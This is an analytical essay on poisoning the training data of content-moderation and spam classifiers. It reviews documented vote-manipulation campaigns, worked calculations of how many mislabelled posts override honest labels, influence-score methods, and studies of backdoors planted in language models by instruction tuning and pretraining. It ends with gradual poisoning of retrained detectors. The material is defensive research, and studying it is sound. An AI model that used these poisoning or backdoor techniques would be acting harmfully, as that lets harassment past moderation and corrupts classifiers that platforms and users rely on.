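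The best measurements come from *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011), which studied four months of voting data from a large webmail provider. Spammers used bots to control hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The researchers' detection method found 1.1 million accounts that may have been compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. They report that the votes caused the provider to mislabel spam as legitimate, which let the spammers' IP addresses keep sending for longer.

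Outsiders have therefore placed false labels in a working system on a large scale, and probably benefited from it. This is good evidence that attackers can reach the training data, at least for email. The evidence for the premise about payoff is weaker, because the benefit described in both the Hotmail and webmail cases was that a sender stayed unblocked, and neither case shows that a retrained classifier began to accept a kind of text it used to catch.

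### No documented case on a social platform

No published case shows anyone successfully poisoning a social platform's moderation classifier. The closest thing to a recorded attempt is Operation Google, the 2016 plan against Jigsaw's abuse detection tools, and it had little visible effect.

Attackers on social platforms have the means to send false reports in bulk. *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship* describes an attack on Twitter after a Russian parliamentary election, in which someone used 25,860 fraudulent accounts to send 440,793 tweets and drown out political discussion. The attacker had bought thousands of the accounts from a commercial spam service. But Twitter's filters were at most an obstacle to this attack, not its target.

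Bursztein also describes people who abuse feedback to hurt legitimate content. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push down its ranking. A reporting campaign would need the same kind of behaviour, though app ratings aren't training labels for a moderation model.

Hershkovitz writes that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". His four main cases are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, manipulation of Wikipedia and the image dataset LAION, a Russian-linked propaganda network, and a study on dosing the drug warfarin. They support this broad claim to varying degrees, but none of them involves a moderation classifier.

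### The dispute over whether it happens

People who build spam filters have been arguing for over twenty years about whether poisoning works. When Graham-Cumming reviewed the evidence, he noticed that opinions followed commercial interests. Companies that sold other kinds of filter said poisoning worked against Bayesian filters, which score a message by combining word probabilities, while the people behind Bayesian filters said it didn't.

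He concluded that poisoning is "real, but either impractical or defeatable". Many of the attacks he reviewed would now be called evasion, because they add innocent words to a spam message to get that same message through. Some of these worked well, particularly if the spammer could see which messages arrived. One study he cites found that retraining the filter stopped the attacks even when the new training data was poisoned.

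Justin Mason, a developer of the spam filter SpamAssassin, responded to the research in which control of 1% of the training messages made a filter useless. In *interesting paper* (2008), a message to a spam filter mailing list, he wrote that the research closely resembled a report from 2004, and that he hadn't seen spammers use those attacks in the four years since.

Mason was well placed to notice, as he had co-written the 2004 report. It showed that adding common English words to spam could cut a filter's precision from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. However, those attacks make a filter block legitimate mail, which doesn't help a spammer sell anything. His observation also predates the Hotmail lawsuit, the webmail study and the Gmail attempts, but it is still good evidence that a published attack can go unused for years when nobody gains from it.

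The usual reply to sceptics, that successful poisoning leaves few traces, has some support. Ramachandran and colleagues explain that a large campaign of false votes was already running before anyone had a good way to detect it. Public records are also poor. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) notes that few incident databases cover AI security and that most of them depend on media articles rather than reports from the organisations affected. A platform that discovers a poisoned classifier has little reason to tell the media.

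Surveys don't settle how common poisoning is either. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a review of poisoning research, states that several sources confirm poisoning in practice and that industry fears it more than other attacks on machine learning. But that fear doesn't show how often poisoning happens, and the practitioner survey that recorded the labelling sabotage found only two cases among 139 participants.

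The lack of public cases on social platforms is easy to reconcile with a handful of hidden successes but harder to reconcile with poisoning being common. Suppose each successful attack has a 5% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no public case would then be about 60% after ten successes and about 0.6% after a hundred. The 5% is a guess, and a much lower figure would weaken the argument that successful attacks are uncommon.

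The reply also doesn't explain the lack of reported attempts on social platforms. If many people were trying, some would be clumsy and leave traces. Google saw at least four attempts within a few months. Social platforms may keep quiet about theirs, but the more natural explanation is that fewer people try.

### Poisoning compared with rewording a post

Grosse and colleagues assume that attackers act only when the benefit exceeds the cost. By that standard, evading a trained model is a strong alternative to poisoning it. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) cites research in which altered text reduced the accuracy of classifiers to nearly zero. In the survey of 139 practitioners, one participant had watched users test different comments against the company's abuse and spam models and share what they learned. Bursztein describes underground services that disguise malicious files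 to get them past antivirus software and offer a warranty.

A poisoner has to do the work before finding out whether it succeeded. Moving 200,000 messages a day out of junk folders, at five seconds a click, takes about 278 hours of work, or 35 people on eight-hour shifts. A Microsoft staff blog (2010) remarked that few spammers would put in that much effort. Bots on hijacked accounts reduce the labour, but the attacker still has to wait for the platform to retrain. Bursztein advises platforms to give people who probe their filters as little feedback as possible, and to delay it. This slows down people trying to evade the filter, and poisoners get even less feedback than they do.

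Spammers probably turned to poisoning because rewording doesn't solve their whole problem. Rewording takes them especially little effort, since they can send one new version a million times, but a message from a blocked IP address stays blocked whatever it says. False "not spam" votes can protect the address. Attackers gain no such benefit from poisoning a moderation classifier that uses only the text, so the email cases probably overstate how attractive poisoning would be on a social platform. They are a better guide where the platform also scores accounts by their history.

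Poisoning makes more sense when the exact wording matters, as with a particular slur or slogan. But everyone who wants to use that phrase would benefit from the changed classifier, whether or not they helped poison it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. The more likely attackers are therefore a single well-funded actor or a group whose members are happy to contribute for free.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that hopes to make future AI models unreliable by feeding them bad data. A Reddit community devoted to the idea, founded in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Coordinated posts briefly caused DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken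 no action against the community because its content was clearly satire.

This is evidence that many people like the idea of poisoning AI and that some will work on it unpaid, but not that anyone has attacked moderation models. The targets are chatbots and AI search, and a search summary can repeat a new post without any retraining. The participants also want the damage to be obvious and funny, whereas someone trying to normalise harassment needs the platform not to notice.

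## How poisoned examples make harmful content look acceptable

The argument's third premise is that poisoned examples can override honest examples with the opposite label, at least for one kind of post.

### A filter simple enough to compute by hand

The contest is easiest to follow in an old spam filter, because such filters score each word separately. SpamBayes, an open-source filter, is the one that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. Its word score comes from Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*. With harmful posts in place of spam, the score of a word w is

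p(w) = b(w) / (b(w) + g(w))

where b(w) is the share of harmful training posts that contain the word and g(w) is the share of acceptable ones that do. A score near 1 means that the word is typical of harmful posts.

In a hypothetical training set, a term occurs in 40 of 1,000 harmful posts and 10 of 1,000 acceptable ones, so its score is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.80. An attacker then gets 70 more posts containing the term into the training set, all labelled "acceptable", which make up 3.4% of the new set.

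| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts with the term | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Acceptable posts with the term | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 80 of 1,070 (7.5%) |
| Score of the term | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Score of an untouched term with the same counts | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The untouched term's score rises slightly because none of the 70 new posts contain it, so it now occurs in a smaller share of the acceptable posts. Nelson and colleagues saw the reverse with attack emails labelled "spam". The scores of the words in those emails typically rose a lot, while those of other words fell a little. They studied only that label but noted that attack emails labelled as wanted mail could make a more powerful attack that puts spam in the inbox.

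An attacker needs many more poisoned posts when the term is common. In the example, 32 poisoned posts would bring the score below 0.50. If the term were ten times as common, occurring in 400 harmful and 100 acceptable posts, the attacker would need just over 500. The original 70 would only lower the score from 0.80 to 0.72.

Very rare terms need separate treatment, because a word that has appeared in a single harmful post would otherwise get a score of 1.0. Robinson corrects for this by mixing the score with a neutral starting value:

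f(w) = (s × x + n × p(w)) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training posts with the word, x is the score assumed for a word that appears in none of them, and s is the weight of that assumption. Robinson suggests starting with x = 0.5 and s = 1, which gives the word seen once a score of 0.75 instead of 1.0. The correction barely changes the score of the term in the table.

With the correction, a newly coined term starts at 0.50, and only five posts labelled "acceptable" lower it to 0.08. The attacker gains less from this than it seems, since the filter wasn't treating the term as a warning sign anyway, but the poisoned posts delay the filter in learning that the term is harmful. In an otherwise clean set of 2,000 posts, two honest examples labelled "harmful" would raise the term above 0.80, but after the five poisoned posts it takes 22.

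SpamBayes scores a post by combining the scores of its most telling words into one number between 0 and 1. Suppose that a harassing post contains three of these words, each with the counts in the table. Robinson's method gives the post 0.91 before poisoning. If the 70 poisoned posts contain only one of the three words, the harassing post still gets 0.76, because the other two words still indicate harassment. If they contain all three, it gets 0.27. The poisoned posts therefore have to resemble the posts they are meant to protect, and sharing a few words may not be enough.

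Nelson and colleagues measured how close the resemblance has to be in the reverse setting, where the attacker wants the filter to block one particular legitimate email. They started with a clean inbox of 5,000 messages. When the attacker had a 50% chance of guessing each word of the email and sent 100 attack messages, the filter misclassified the email 32% of the time. With 300 attack messages and only 30% of the words guessed, the filter's verdict changed for 60% of the emails. Each result is based on 20 target emails, so the percentages are rough, but partial knowledge of an email was clearly enough to change the filter's verdict in many cases.

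### What carries over to neural classifiers

Most current classifiers are neural networks, which convert a whole post into a long list of numbers and classify it from those, rather than scoring each word separately. Posts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, so a poisoned example can change how the model classifies a paraphrase that shares hardly any words with it, and an attacker doesn't have to anticipate every wording. Correctly labelled examples generalise too, however, so harassment that reviewers caught in other wordings also works against the poisoned examples.

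Poisoned examples influence a network because training calculates a penalty, called the loss, for each example and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce it. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the label. If the model assigns a 90% probability to "harmful" and the post is labeled "harmful", the loss is 0.11. If the post is labeled "acceptable", the loss is 2.30.

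When a classifier uses the standard logistic function to turn a raw score into a probability, each training example pushes the score in proportion to the gap between that probability and the example's label. If the model gives a post's true label a probability of 0.9, the gap is 0.1 when the post is labelled correctly and 0.9 when it is mislabelled. A mislabelled post therefore pushes the score nine times as hard as a correctly labelled post of the same kind, which is one reason a small number of poisoned examples can change a confident model's predictions.

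The advantage shrinks as the attack succeeds. Once the model is only 50% sure, true and false labels push equally hard. If the model can't tell the poisoned posts from the honest ones, it settles where the two sides balance. With m honest examples labelled "harmful" and k poisoned ones labelled "acceptable", it will consider such a post harmful with probability

m / (m + k)

With 40 honest examples and 70 poisoned ones, the formula gives 0.36, close to the word filter's result. The formula doesn't include the size of the rest of the training set, so a million posts about football do little to correct what the model has wrongly learned about one type of harassment.

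This calculation assumes that the model cannot distinguish poisoned posts from honest ones, but a large network may be able to. If the poisoned posts share a feature that the honest ones lack, the network can fit both sets of labels by learning that the feature makes a post acceptable. It can also memorise a few odd examples without classifying other posts differently, in which case the attack fails.

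There is some evidence that the simple picture remains useful for large models. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used a model that only counts words and short phrases to reason about which examples would affect a language model with billions of parameters, and found the approximation surprisingly effective.

### What changes and what stays normal

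Label flipping, targeted poisoning and backdoors can overlap, although they are often presented as alternative attacks. Label flipping is a method, targeted poisoning is a goal, and a backdoor is a rule the model learns. For example, an attacker can flip labels to plant a backdoor. For a platform, it is more useful to distinguish attacks by which moderation decisions they change.

| Attack | What changes | What stays normal |
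|---|---|---|
| Flipping labels at random | Verdicts of all kinds, if the attack is large enough | Often little, though some models resist it |
| Flipping labels on one kind of post | Verdicts on that kind of post | Most other verdicts |
| Targeting a particular post | The verdict on that post, and perhaps on close variants | Almost everything else |
| Planting a backdoor | Verdicts on posts that contain the trigger | Verdicts on the same posts without it |

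Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the first and last rows directly. They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 small images of handwritten digits and tested them on 2,000 more. In one condition, they gave randomly chosen training images a wrong label. In the other, they added a small mark to some images and labelled all of those as the same digit. These are the results when the attacker controlled 20% of the training images:

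| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after random flips | Accuracy after backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |

Backdoor success is the share of marked test images that the classifier assigned to the attacker's chosen digit. Backdoor success was at least 96.7% in every test, including those with pictures of clothing and lower poisoning rates. No backdoor reduced ordinary accuracy by more than 3.3 percentage points.

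Khan and Abusaqer conclude that label flipping is visible in standard metrics and backdoors mostly aren't. The random forest fits this conclusion less well because it lost less than one point of accuracy even with a fifth of its labels wrong. A platform that used a random forest and monitored only its accuracy might have missed both attacks. The images are also far simpler than social media posts, and 20% is a very high poisoning rate.

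Randomly flipped labels are a poor model of someone trying to normalise harassment, because they partly cancel out, like scattered labelling mistakes. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) studies a closer match, an attack in which all the false labels concern one group of posts. If that group is distinct enough from other posts, the model can learn to misclassify it without changing its behaviour elsewhere. As *Fragile Giants* (2024) points out, the attacker targets a whole distribution rather than a known list of items, so the errors can extend to posts nobody has written yet.

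The distinctness condition matters a lot in moderation because some harmful content doesn't meet it. Posts containing a slur with only one meaning form a fairly distinct group, but many veiled threats read like ordinary conversation. An attack on a category without clear boundaries will either cause errors on similar posts outside it, where they are easier to notice, or fail to cover the whole category.

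A backdoor avoids most of this problem. If the trigger never occurs in clean training data, no clean example contradicts the attacker's rule, so m in the formula above is effectively zero. However, the backdoor helps only people who know the trigger and include it in their posts, whereas normalisation needs no trigger.

The trigger for a backdoor can be something people would write anyway, such as a person's name. If a classifier learned from poisoned examples that any post mentioning that person is acceptable, it would accept posts harassing them, even from people who didn't know the backdoor existed.

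### How much one example contributes

In the word filter, the effect of a single post is easy to find by redoing the division without it. Retraining a neural network without each of its examples in turn would take far too long, so researchers instead compute influence scores, which estimate how much one training example pushed the model towards or away from a given verdict.

A widely used method, TracIn, comes from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. Its name is short for "tracing gradient descent influence". The gradient of the loss on an example is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest. Training moves the weights a small step the other way. TracIn compares the gradient for a training example z with the gradient for a test example z′:

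influence of z on z′ = Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′)

Here ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ is its gradient, wᵢ is the model's weights at the i-th checkpoint (a copy saved during training), and ηᵢ is the size of the training steps around that time. The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results, and the sum runs over the checkpoints.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the loss gradient is (2, 1) for a harassing test post and (3, −1) for a training post. The dot product is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so with a step size of 0.1, training on that post lowers the loss on the test post by about 0.5. For another training post with gradient (−2, 1), the dot product is −3, so training on it raises the test post's loss by about 0.3.

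Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. If the right verdict on a test post is "harmful", an opponent pushes the model towards accepting it. Even a correctly labelled example can be an opponent. Friends who insult each other in fun may use the same words as a harasser, so an example of their banter, correctly labelled as acceptable, can push the model towards accepting harassment. This effect makes clean-label poisoning possible.

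The scores are estimates, and their quality varies. Garima and colleagues tested the version that follows every step of training on a small digit classifier with 240,000 weights. They found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted effect of each step and the actual change in loss. The practical version uses only some checkpoints, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of AI systems, warns that this may make it less accurate. In the digit experiment, a checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did, because by the end the loss had flattened out and the gradients were small. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that the theory behind the ideal version assumes training on one example at a time, which would be far too slow for real models.

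An older definition measures an example's influence by how much the loss would change if the model were retrained without it. This measure can differ greatly from TracIn's when the data contains near copies. Removing one of fifty similar posts changes almost nothing, because the model learns the same thing from the other forty-nine, so each post looks harmless on its own. TracIn assigns each post a share of the group's effect on the loss. A leave-one-out score would therefore understate the combined effect of poisoned posts that paraphrase one another.

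### An attack on misogyny detection

*The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation* (2025) is the study closest to an attack on a working moderation model. Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues aimed to make classifiers accept particular misogynistic comments. They were interested in communities with a record of promoting violence, such as the incel movement, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships.

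Earlier attacks of this sort usually relied on a trigger phrase, but Enneifer and colleagues used none. They searched the existing training data for examples that were "opponents" of the comment they wanted to protect, then added copies or paraphrases of them to the training set. They measured how often the attack succeeded, how many poisoned examples it needed, and how well the classifier still performed on other comments.

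On two datasets, a small fraction of poisoned examples could change how the model classified the chosen comment, while performance on other comments barely changed. The attack also transferred from one model to another, so an attacker might plan it on their own model and still affect a platform's classifier whose weights are secret. This removes a common objection to attacks based on influence scores, that computing the scores requires the victim's gradients and checkpoints.

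Even when poisoned examples transfer to another model, an attacker still needs training data that resembles the platform's, because the platform's choice of posts and labels determines which training examples are a comment's opponents. A researcher using a published dataset knows both the posts and the labels, but an outsider normally doesn't.

The study is good evidence that poisoning can change selected verdicts without damaging a text classifier's overall performance. It is weaker evidence for normalisation, because the attacks protected specific comments, and unchanged performance on the rest suggests that the effect didn't spread far beyond them. A broader attack would be more useful to an attacker but harder to hide. A classifier that had learned to accept a whole kind of misogyny would make errors on every comment of that kind, and anyone who tested for it would find them.

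The narrow target also makes the attack's benefit doubtful, since anyone who wants to publish one comment can reword it. An attack on a single item makes sense mainly when the attacker can't edit the item. Several of the same researchers had considered such a case earlier. In *Adversarial Data Poisoning for Fake News Detection*, Siciliano, Maiano and colleagues (2023) imagine an attacker who wants a detector to misjudge a news story that somebody else wrote. The detector keeps learning from new data, so the attacker can add poisoned examples without changing the story. On a social platform, the equivalent might be a viral post that thousands of people have already shared. Their first tests used logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, and its vulnerability varied with the complexity of the model and the type of attack.

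### From one task to others

Language models created a new way for the effects of poisoned examples to spread, from one task to another. Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks, each described in words, so that it can later do tasks it has never seen. In 2023, Wan and colleagues asked whether the effects of poisoned examples would also carry over to new tasks.

Researchers tuned versions of the language model T5 with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets. Half were about sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) and half were about detecting toxic language. The researchers planted poisoned examples in five of the ten to create a backdoor that would make the model treat any text containing a certain phrase as positive or harmless. They mostly used the name of a fictional character as the phrase. They then tested the model on thirteen tasks that had not been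 part of its training, nine of which concerned problems like hate speech and attacks on someone's identity.

With enough poisoned examples, the larger models misjudged nearly all the negative or toxic test texts that contained the name. With 100 falsely labelled examples, the error rate was 92.8%, while accuracy on ordinary texts was unaffected. Correctly labelled examples also worked, but 100 of them produced a lower error rate of 55.6%.

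The paper's "as few as 100" poisoned examples made up about 2% of the training data, because the models trained on only about 500 examples per dataset, or some 5,000 in all. The results also varied between training runs and types of task. In a separate comparison, 100 selected examples with false labels caused errors on 70.7% of texts in the toxicity tasks, compared with 37.7% for examples picked at random. On the sentiment tasks, the random examples caused more errors. For moderation, the toxicity figures are probably a better starting point than the average.

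The models learned the false association with the name much more slowly than they learned to classify ordinary texts. The error rate on texts with the name was 21.4% after two passes through the data and reached 92.8% only after all ten. A model first learns the patterns that many examples share, and only later the exceptions. Stopping training early would have prevented most of the damage, but it would have reduced ordinary accuracy by 4.5%.

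Wan and colleagues also found that larger models were easier to poison in this way. The 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million-parameter one. But in a second experiment, when they tried to make models fail at every sort of task, the largest model was the most resistant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that planting a backdoor took about the same number of poisoned documents in large language models as in small ones. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, and the backdoor made the models produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the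 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

When the researchers tuned an existing chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. This fits the earlier calculation, in which unrelated examples hardly affect the outcome.

Souly and colleagues varied the amount of harmless data but always included exactly one refusal of a harmful request for each poisoned example, so their experiment doesn't show that correctly labelled examples have no effect. The refusals also lacked the trigger, so they didn't contradict the backdoor. If an attacker tries to normalise a kind of harassment without a trigger, correctly labelled examples do contradict the false label, and the more of them there are, the more poisoned examples the attacker should need. It is therefore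 reasonable to expect a near-constant number of poisoned examples to be enough for a backdoor, but not for normalisation.

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps after the poisoning, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data, but the researchers could not explain the differences from the three mixtures they tested.

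Language models used as safety classifiers are also vulnerable. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports false-negative rates of up to 96% at a poisoning rate of 1%.

### From the laboratory to a platform

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers placed the poisoned examples in the training set themselves. Nelson and colleagues use the term "contamination assumption" for the premise that an attacker can get data into the training set. On a real platform, doing so would take most of the effort. If a platform trained on one post in 500, chosen at random, an attacker would have to publish about 35,000 posts to place the 70 from the word-score example. Those 70 posts would also have to be labeled "acceptable".

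Poisoning rates can also understate how much material an attack involves. The 1% attack on SpamBayes used emails that each contained an entire dictionary or a comparably large word list. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as much text as all the original mail combined. A limit on post length would prevent this particular attack, whatever share of the posts the attacker controlled.

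Laboratory datasets are small and fixed, whereas a platform's data changes between training runs. Reviewers may label many more examples of the same harassment while the attacker is still collecting accounts.

The test of success also differs, because experiments usually count a wrong verdict as a success, while on a platform a weakened verdict may only change who looks at the post. With the illustrative cut-offs from earlier, a post whose score drops from 0.97 to 0.75 goes to a reviewer instead of being deleted automatically. The reviewer will probably remove it and label it "harmful", which gives the next model a correctly labelled example that can help correct the effect of the attack. To have posts published without review, the attacker has to push their scores below 0.60.

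Small tuning sets can make an attacker's job easier. Meta's researchers have tuned moderation models on a few hundred expert labels, and poisoning 1% of a set of 500 takes only five examples. Outsiders can't easily reach such a set, but an insider or a dishonest annotator might. Souly and colleagues write that companies often get tuning data from external contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, and that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than the poisoning of public web pages.

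Attacks are also harder to detect when they target a rare kind of harm. NIST notes that standard performance metrics usually reveal attacks that degrade a whole model, but an attack on one rare kind of harassment barely changes overall accuracy. A test set with only three examples of that harassment could not reliably show that the model had become worse at detecting it.

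## Gradual poisoning over repeated retraining

Most of the experiments described so far poison a model once and then test it. Platforms, however, retrain their models repeatedly and may train the next one partly on posts that the current one accepted. An attacker can then get slightly unusual posts accepted, wait until the platform trains on them, and submit slightly more unusual posts, which the new model accepts. Each batch only has to pass the model in use at the time, so none of it needs to look extreme. A platform that compares each new model only with the previous one could miss the cumulative change.

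The clearest mathematical analysis of gradual poisoning deals with a system much simpler than a moderation classifier. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) studies an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal data look like and flags everything else.

### A detector that learns from what it accepts

The detector treats each item as a point in space. It stores the average c of past data and a fixed radius r, and it accepts a new point x if

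‖x − c‖ ≤ r

which means that the distance from x to the average is no more than the radius. Accepted points then change the average, while rejected points have no effect on it. This keeps gross outliers out of the training data but admits anything just inside the boundary.

Suppose the average is at 0 on a number line, the radius is 1, and an attacker wants the detector to accept a point at 1.5. The attacker first sends a point at 1.0, exactly on the boundary, and the detector accepts it. If each new point has a weight of one tenth, the average moves to 0.1 and the boundary to 1.1, so the attacker sends the next point at 1.1. After five points, the average is at 0.5 and the boundary is at 1.5, so the detector accepts the point at 1.5.

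Kloft and Laskov prove that no other choice of point moves the average further in one step. They assume the attacker always knows the algorithm and the current average, which is more than an outsider would normally know about a platform's model. They measure progress as D, the number of radii the average has moved towards the target. In the example, D ends at 0.5.

### Unlimited memory and fixed windows

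If the detector never discards data, each new point counts for less than the one before, because the average covers more and more points. Starting from n honest points, an attacker who sends i points can achieve at most

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

so a shift of D takes at least n(e^D − 1) attack points. The number grows exponentially with the shift. Nelson and Joseph had found this in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov give another proof.

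Unlimited memory also makes the detector slower to follow real changes, which is the reason for retraining it in the first place. A detector can instead keep a fixed window of n points and discard something whenever a new point arrives. In the simplest version, it subtracts one point's worth of the current average. Each new point then always has a weight of 1/n, and the best attack achieves

D = i/n

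The cost now grows only linearly. For n = 1,000, the approximate numbers of attack points are:

| Shift in radii | Unlimited memory | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The figure of 0.18 comes from Kloft and Laskov's experiments, where the most distant of the 20 real software attacks lay about that far outside the boundary. At that distance, the attacker needs only 17 more points when the model has unlimited memory. The exponential result therefore offers little protection when the model only just rejects the attacker's content.

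Changing which old point the detector discards doesn't solve the problem. If it discards a random point, the shift shows the same linear growth on average. Discarding the old point most similar to the new one keeps the data varied, but the shift still grew linearly in simulations, and with many dimensions it grew even faster than under the simplest rule. Neural text classifiers represent posts in many dimensions, so a platform that removes near-duplicates by keeping the newest copy shouldn't assume this slows an attacker down.

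### A ceiling when honest data keep arriving

The results so far assume that the attacker supplies every new point. Now suppose the attacker supplies a share v of them and honest users supply the rest.

Set the radius to 1 and the original average to 0, and measure positions along the line towards the target. When a point arrives at position x, the simplest fixed-window rule moves the average from D to

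D + (x − D)/n

With probability v, the point is the attacker's and lies on the boundary, at D + 1. With probability 1 − v, it is honest and lies at 0 on average. The expected position of the new point is therefore v(D + 1), and the expected change in D is

[v(D + 1) − D]/n = [v − (1 − v)D]/n

The attacker's push, v, stays the same, but the pull of the honest data, (1 − v)D, grows as the average moves away from them. The two balance at

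D = v/(1 − v)

Starting from 0, the expected shift approaches this value but never exceeds it. With 5% of the data, the attacker can expect to move the average by at most about 0.05 radii, and with 20% by at most 0.25. (Just after this result, the paper prints an inequality the wrong way round. An attack fails if it needs a shift larger than v/(1 − v), not smaller.)

The attacker gains little by prolonging the attack here. If the attacker supplies 5% of incoming points and the window holds 1,000 points, the expected shift reaches half its upper limit after about 730 arrivals, of which only about 36 are the attacker's.

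Platforms usually retrain in batches rather than after every post, but the same ceiling can apply. If each retraining replaced the whole dataset, the shift would be v after one round, v + v² after two and v + v² + v³ after three, approaching v/(1 − v). For an attacker with a 20% share, the shift would be 0.20 after one round, 0.24 after two and 0.248 after three. Repeating the attack multiplies the effect of a single round by at most 1/(1 − v), which is 1.05 for a share of 5% but 5 for a share of 80%. In this model, gradual poisoning adds much to an ordinary attack only if the attacker supplies a large part of the data.

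Kloft and Laskov tested the formula on ten days of web traffic from a German research institute, using 20 real exploits (attacks on software flaws) as targets. It predicted that the attacker would need to control between 5.5% of the traffic, for the exploit closest to normal traffic, and 15.2%, for the one furthest from it. Simulated attacks closely matched both predictions. For the closest exploit, the attack failed with 4.5% of the traffic and succeeded with 6%. For the furthest, it failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

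### What the ceiling assumes

The derivation assumes that the honest data stay centred on 0. If their average drifts a distance m towards the target, the same calculation gives a ceiling of m + v/(1 − v), so the attacker can move the model further without adding more poisoned data. Language on a platform drifts constantly, and an attacker may be able to encourage the drift. In Operation Google, people began using the code words in earnest, whatever the organisers had planned. Sincere users who adopt a new usage count as honest data in the formula, but they move the average towards the attacker's target.

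The derivation also assumes that the detector goes on accepting honest points. As the boundary moves, some of them fall outside it and stop pulling the average back, so the shift speeds up. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to return to a safe earlier state if the detector rejects more than a share α of honest points. The ceiling then becomes

[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

For v = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 instead of 0.053, so the protection is almost as strong. But the operator has to know which rejected points were honest. A platform could learn this from reviewers and successful appeals, though both take time.

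Of the analysis's assumptions, the single centre fits moderation worst. The mathematics allows complicated boundaries, because it still works after a transformation of the data that turns a sphere into an irregular shape. Even then, every point contributes to the same average, so an honest post about football counteracts the attack as much as an honest post about the attacker's topic. A moderation classifier, however, can change its verdicts on one slang term while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. The attacker may then be limited by their share of the examples about that term, rather than their share of the whole training set.

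### A tiny share overall and a large one locally

Suppose that an attacker places 400 posts in a training set of a million. This is how the ceiling changes with the set of examples that the 400 have to compete against (all the sizes are hypothetical and include the attacker's posts):

| Competing examples | Number | Attacker's share | Ceiling in radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole training set | 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 0.0004 |
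| Posts from one small community | 2,000 | 20% | 0.25 |
| Posts with one slang term | 500 | 80% | 4 |

For the slang term, even the ceiling of 4 is too optimistic. Once the average has moved by more than one radius, an honest post at the old average falls outside the boundary, so the detector no longer learns from it. An attacker with more than half the relevant examples can push the average past that point, after which fewer and fewer honest posts hold it back.

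The classifier determines how far poisoned examples compete only with honest examples of the same term. For a filter that scores each word separately, the slang figures are the best guide. For a neural classifier, honest examples about related terms should partly counteract the poison, so the right figure probably lies between the extremes. This is an inference from a simple model, not a measurement, but it is consistent with other evidence. Souly and colleagues found that the amount of unrelated clean data made little difference to how many poisoned examples a backdoor needed.

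Small communities would also recover slowly. After the attacker stops, a detector that trains on a fixed window of n posts needs about 0.69n honest posts to halve the shift, provided it still accepts them. If the window holds 500 posts with the slang term and ten honest ones appear each week, that takes about 35 weeks. A detector that keeps all its data needs as many new honest posts as it has already collected, including the poisoned ones. Keeping old data therefore slows recovery, although it also makes the model harder to poison at first.

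An attacker who starts using a term before anyone else supplies nearly all its early examples, but gains little from normalising it while hardly anyone else uses it. If the term catches on, other people's posts begin to dilute the attacker's. But some of those posts will be harmful too, and any that the model accepts and the platform reuses as acceptable examples shift the model in the same direction as the poison. The share v then includes everyone who posts such content, whether or not they know about the attack.

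### Experiments on network detectors

The best-known experiments on slow poisoning used a detector for unusual traffic on a backbone network, the main lines that carry internet traffic between cities. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that explained most of the variation in its data, and flagged traffic that didn't fit them. The attacker wanted to flood part of the network without setting off an alarm, so it first added junk traffic so that the detector would learn to treat large swings as normal.

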